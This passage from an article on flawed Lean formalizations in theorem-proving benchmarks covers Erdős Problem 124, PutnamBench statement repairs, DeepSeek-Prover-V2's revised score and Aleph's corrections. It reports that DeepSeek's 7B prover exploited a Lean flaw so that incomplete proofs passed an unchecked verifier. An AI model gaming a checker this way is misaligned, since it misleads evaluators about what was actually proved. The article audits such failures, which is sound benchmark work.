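One problem in that collection became well known in November 2025, when Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved it. The problem, posed by Paul Erdős, starts with some different whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Their powers form a single list, starting with 1 for each number: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of entries from this list, with each entry used at most once.

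The answer is yes, and the proof is short. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who traced the proof to a known result, Brown's criterion. If a sorted list starts with 1, and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of all earlier entries, then every positive integer is a sum of distinct entries.

To check the condition, let x be the next entry. For each d, the powers of d already listed add up to (y − 1)/(d − 1), where y is the next power of d. Since x is the smallest entry still to come, y is at least x. The entries so far therefore add up to at least (x − 1) times the sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1), which is at least x − 1.

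The harder version leaves out the 1s, and possibly more of the small powers, and requires the chosen numbers to have no common factor. Both versions appear in a copy of the updated problem, Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #124*. With 3, 4 and 7, the list now starts 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, so numbers such as 5, 6 and 8 cannot be formed as sums, and Brown's criterion fails at the first entry.

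Ammanamanchi and colleagues, citing a December 2025 post by Boris Alexeev on the Xena Project blog, call this a misformalization that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who collects Erdős's problems on a website, gave a different account in a Lean community discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). He said Erdős had asked the easy version himself in two 1997 problem collections, while the harder one came from a 1996 paper with three co-authors. Bloom speculated that Erdős had miswritten the problem the second time.

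Bloom's account seems the better one. If the Lean theorem matches what Erdős wrote in 1997, the translation was correct and the error was in the English, as with the seven Annals papers. Alexeev's post also describes translation errors that Aristotle exposed. The Lean version of Problem 480, for instance, had m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

Kevin Buzzard had asked in the same discussion for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement before people got excited. Joseph Myers suggested regularly running provers on all of Formal Conjectures and reporting the misformalized statements along with the successes and failures. The collection has since split the problem into two theorems. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* credits Alexeev and Aristotle with the version that includes the 1s and states the harder version separately.

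## PutnamBench: DeepSeek's revised count and later statement repairs

Tsoukalas and colleagues announced PutnamBench to the Lean community in July 2024. They had cross-checked their 640 Lean statements but expected some errors to remain, and they asked for help finding them. They published no Lean proofs, to keep the proofs out of provers' training data.

The first report came 23 minutes later from David Renshaw, who suspected that the formal statement of Problem B5 from 2008, which the team had printed in its paper, was wrong. The problem asks for all functions with a certain property, and the translators had written the property as an optional argument with a default value. Lean uses the default only when someone applies the finished theorem elsewhere, so a proof has to cover every possible property, and no single set of functions is the right answer for all of them. Ten minutes later,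 Adam Topaz found the same error in a second problem. Eric Wieser later found a problem about triangles in three-dimensional space where the translators had used volume for area, which makes every triangle's area zero.

Joseph Myers commented that it is hard to trust a formal statement until someone has formalized a solution to it. Publishing no proofs therefore made the statements harder to trust, though a team can still check its statements by writing proofs and keeping them private.

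By March 2025, eight outside contributors had helped repair statements and add problems, and the benchmark had grown to 657 problems. Scores had hardly changed. The best prover, STP, solved eight problems with 4,096 attempts per problem. Four general models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, solved none with one attempt each per problem.

### DeepSeek's 49 problems

On April 30, 2025, the best score jumped to 49 with *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025). The team had used a general model to split hard theorems into smaller steps and a 7-billion-parameter (7B) prover to fill in the steps, then trained its new provers partly on the assembled proofs. The largest, with 671 billion parameters, solved 22 of PutnamBench's problems with 32 attempts at each, 33 with 128, and 49 with 1,024. The paper reported the score as 49 out of 658, but the prover never tried nine of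 those problems because they did not work with the team's old version of Lean.

The team's small 7B prover also solved 13 problems that the large one had missed, for a combined total of 62. Ren and colleagues presented this as an unexpected skill. The small prover often used an odd technique involving cardinal numbers that the large one never used.

That evening Myers asked, in the Lean community discussion *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), whether validation for PutnamBench includes checking that a proof solves the intended problem. He got no answer for a month, because by the next morning people were asking whether some of the proofs were valid.

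### Three proofs that the kernel never checked

Wang Jingting had noticed that the two PutnamBench proofs printed in the paper's appendix, both by the 7B prover, didn't seem to prove anything difficult. Pietro Monticone ran them and confirmed that they were incomplete. He also found a third bad proof, in DeepSeek's published solutions to the validation half of miniF2F. DeepSeek's version of Lean sometimes gave no warning about a gap in a proof and never passed the theorem to the kernel. DeepSeek's checking program counted a proof as successful if there was no warning.

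This is a different fault from misformalization, since the three formal statements could be perfect translations and the proofs would still be worthless.

DeepSeek had published 439 miniF2F proofs, 217 for the test half and 222 for the validation half, so outsiders could check how widespread the problem was. A participant, GasStationManager, adapted SafeVerify, a tool that rechecks each proof with the kernel and compares its theorem with a reference copy. The known bad proof failed and all the others passed, though one ran out of memory and had to be rerun on a bigger machine. The bad proof was in the validation half, so the published test score of 217 out of 244, or 88.9%, was unaffected.

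Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, later audited the 438 proofs remaining in DeepSeek's release, and all passed the strictest kernel check. They also used a program to score how closely each Lean statement resembles its English original, which flagged 15.2% of the test items. Ospanov and colleagues had classed 98 of miniF2F's 244 test statements (40%) as unprovable or simplified, so a similarity score probably misses many flawed statements. Yang and colleagues could not audit Goedel-Prover-V2 because its released "proofs" for miniF2F were the benchmark's own statements with the proofs left blank.

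### How much of the gain was real?

DeepSeek had not published its PutnamBench proofs, and people disagreed about what to expect of them. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, who was worried about misformalized examples and thought the discussion suggested that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". Rute's first reaction was that the numbers might be much too high. He asked DeepSeek to recheck every proof it had claimed on any benchmark and to report any change in the scores. He also pointed out that one proof displayed in the paper was of a misformalized miniF2F theorem.

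Thomas Zhu thought the miniF2F scores were broadly sound, since only one published proof there had used the suspicious command, but he wanted a closer look at PutnamBench. He first thought the 7B prover had run into the flaw by coincidence. A day later he took back much of what he had said, though not his view of the miniF2F scores. He had found that the odd technique with cardinal numbers triggered the flaw in at least one of the printed proofs, and he suspected that it did so everywhere the 7B prover used it. If he was right, the solutions to the 13 extra problems were mostly or entirely worthless.

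Floris van Doorn made fun of one long printed proof for repeating the same few lines, but he found the proofs impressive. He wrote that earlier provers had basically learned to give two useful hints to one of Lean's automated tactics, whereas this one broke a problem into small steps.

Rute soon became less worried about the 49. On May 6, Kevin Buzzard, about to give a talk in Oxford with a slide that said "about 40", asked for an accurate number. Rute told him that nobody knew but that it would probably end up very close to 49. Only one miniF2F proof had failed, and the two bad PutnamBench proofs came from the 7B prover, whose results were not part of the 49.

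DeepSeek took no part in the discussion. Huajian Xin, who had left the company after some early work on the project, explained that the team was on holiday and rarely talks to the public. DeepSeek sent its PutnamBench proofs to George Tsoukalas, who runs the leaderboard, and revised the paper that summer. According to GasStationManager in Jiang's thread, the revised paper says that the 7B prover used the flaw to pass several PutnamBench problems and that the large prover's outputs show no sign of it.

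GasStationManager doubted the second part because the bad miniF2F proof had disappeared from the release and a table of the large prover's results now showed one fewer validation problem solved. But according to the table's original caption, most of the validation proofs were collected during training, when a 7B prover was filling in the steps. The large prover added only two, both of AIME problems, and the bad proof was not of an AIME problem. It therefore probably also came from a 7B prover, which fits DeepSeek's account.

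### Why 49 became 47

On June 3, 2025, Tsoukalas reported that all 49 proofs had passed SafeVerify. He had also read them alongside the informal solutions and found that two of the formal statements had small bugs "making them much easier than they should have been". He passed the corrected statements to DeepSeek, and the new count was 47 out of 657. DeepSeek's revised abstract and *Goedel-Prover-V2* both give 47. *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports that its own model solved 86 problems with 184 attempts at each.

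The whole drop therefore came from weakened statements. The flaw in the proof checking, which had taken up most of the discussion, did not lower the large prover's count on PutnamBench. Tsoukalas had compared the proofs with the intended problems, which also answered Myers's question, at least for this entry.

A check like this can only lower a score. Tsoukalas read the statements that the prover had solved, so he could not have found any unprovable ones. Myers had said in May that, in fairness to the AI, the problems it failed probably included some false statements too. He didn't think this mattered much for a prover that solves 49 of 657 problems, but he expected it to matter once provers reached 80% or 90%.

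A rough estimate supports him. PutnamBench repaired another 15 statements in December 2025. DeepSeek's prover solved about 7% of the benchmark, so it would have gained about one problem from the repairs if those 15 were of typical difficulty. Whether the count is 47 or 48, it is about six times STP's eight.

Tsoukalas, who had read all 49 proofs, called the prover "a step change" and said its proofs were much more complex than those in earlier submissions. Van Doorn, who had seen only the printed proofs, had a similar impression. Two faulty statements seem unlikely to account for these impressions.

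### Aleph's fifteen corrections

Provers reached the range Myers had in mind within the year.

| Prover | Reported | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | July 2024 | 1 of 640 |
| STP | March 2025 | 8 of 657 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 49 of 658 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, corrected | June 2025 | 47 of 657 |
| Hilbert | by December 2025 | 462 of 660 |
| Aleph, first run | by December 2025 | 500 of 660 |
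| Aleph, second run | December 2025 | 637 of 672 |
| Aleph | August 2026 | 672 of 672 |

Hilbert is a prover from Apple and the University of California San Diego. Aleph is a prover from Logical Intelligence, which limited its first run to $100 per problem. After 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition were added to the benchmark, the company ran Aleph on the 172 problems it had not yet solved, with a limit of $300 each, and Aleph solved 137. The company describes this as a single attempt per problem, but each attempt involved 4,241 calls to Lean on average, which is very different from a single attempt by a prover that writes a proof and stops.

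Aleph worked with both the English problem and the Lean theorem. It found 15 problems where the two didn't match and proposed a correction for each. The company's staff checked each correction by hand. A contributor with the username logical-ivan then submitted repairs to 15 statements, with a reason for each, and Tsoukalas accepted them on December 30, 2025.

One of these is Problem B3 from 1999. Let S(x, y) be the sum of xᵐyⁿ over all positive integers m and n for which m/n is between 1/2 and 2. The problem is to find the limit of

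(1 − xy²)(1 − x²y) S(x, y)

as x and y approach 1 from below, and the answer is 3. The old theorem had the conditions 1/2 ≤ m/n and m/n ≤ 2 but didn't specify that the fractions were real numbers. Lean therefore used the division for natural numbers, so 3/4 became 0. By the same rule 1/2 is also 0, and the first condition excludes nothing. The second condition admits every pair with m less than 3n, since 5/2, for example, becomes 2.

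With all these extra terms, the sum is

xy(1 + x + x²y) / ((1 − y)(1 − x³y)).

The misformalized expression tends to 27/4 if x and y approach 1 at the same rate, but to 60/7 if x stays twice as far from 1 as y does. It therefore has no limit, and the theorem was false whatever answer it contained. The repair marks the fractions as real numbers.

Problem A5 from 2003 had a wrong index. A Dyck n-path consists of n up-steps and n down-steps, starts at ground level and never goes below it. A "return" is a maximal run of consecutive down-steps that ends at ground level. Contestants have to show that the Dyck n-paths with no return of even length correspond one to one with the Dyck (n − 1)-paths. For n = 2, the path up-up-down-down is excluded because it has a return of length 2. The only other path, up-down-up-down, has two returns of length 1, so it stays and corresponds to the only Dyck 1-path.

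In the Lean theorem, p k is −1 if step k goes down, and a return runs from just after position i to position j. The theorem should have required p k = −1 for every k in that stretch, but the translator typed p i = −1, a one-letter error that has since been fixed. A return must be as long as possible, so step i, which comes just before it, has to be an up-step, and no return can meet the mistyped condition. Every path then counts as having no return of even length, and for n = 2 the theorem claims a one-to-one correspondence between two paths and one path, which is impossible.

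Sometimes the supplied answer was wrong too. The answer to Problem A4 from 2022 is the expected value of a sum that can't be negative, but the supplied answer was 2e^(−1/2) − 3, or about −1.8. The correct answer is 2e^(1/2) − 3, or about 0.3.

Problem A5 from 1997 asks whether the number of ordered lists of ten positive integers whose reciprocals add up to 1 is odd or even. The usual solution pairs off lists that differ only by swapping two entries. The old Lean theorem counted only lists in increasing order, where no such swap is possible. It may have been true or false, but it was harder than the competition problem.

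Aleph would be expected to find faults of this kind, because it was working on the problems left over from its first run, and an unprovable statement always ends up among those. A weakened statement is more likely to be solved early, after which nobody has a reason to look at it again. Tsoukalas's reading of DeepSeek's proofs had the opposite bias. Now that Aleph has solved all 672 problems, someone would have to find any remaining faults by reading proofs, as he did. That would be slow, because the proofs from Aleph's second run average 1,285 lines.

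### Who approves a correction, and who gets rescored

Logical Intelligence had an interest in these repairs, because its score rose whenever one made an impossible problem solvable. Several of the 15 repairs make a theorem easier by adding an assumption. For instance, Problem B4 from 1964 asks how many regions n great circles cut a sphere into, and the repaired theorem requires the circles to be different. This repair is plainly right, because two copies of the same circle make two regions, while two different circles make four.

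The company's staff did the first check, but Tsoukalas made the decision, and anyone can compare the changes with the English problems. That seems reasonable for a one-letter typo, but a debatable assumption would be better reviewed by someone who works for neither the company nor the benchmark. The timing was also a little awkward, since the leaderboard listed Aleph's 637 on December 22, eight days before Tsoukalas merged the repairs.

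The 15 problems make up 2.2% of the benchmark. Without them, Aleph would have had 622 of 672, or 92.6%.

After statements are repaired, it is easier to lower an earlier prover's score than to raise it. If a repair strengthens a statement that was too weak, the maintainers can check whether the old proof still works for the new statement, which takes almost no compute. If a repair makes an unprovable statement provable, there is no old proof to check, and someone has to pay to run the old prover again.

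Logical Intelligence compared its score of 637 out of 672 with Hilbert's 462 out of 660, which predates the repairs. Hilbert solved 70% of the problems it tried, so it might have gained about ten from the 15 repairs. Aleph's first run is a fairer comparison because it covered the same 660 problems and the company excluded from it every problem whose statement had changed. Aleph solved 38 more problems than Hilbert in that run, so Hilbert would still have trailed if it had solved all 15 repaired problems.
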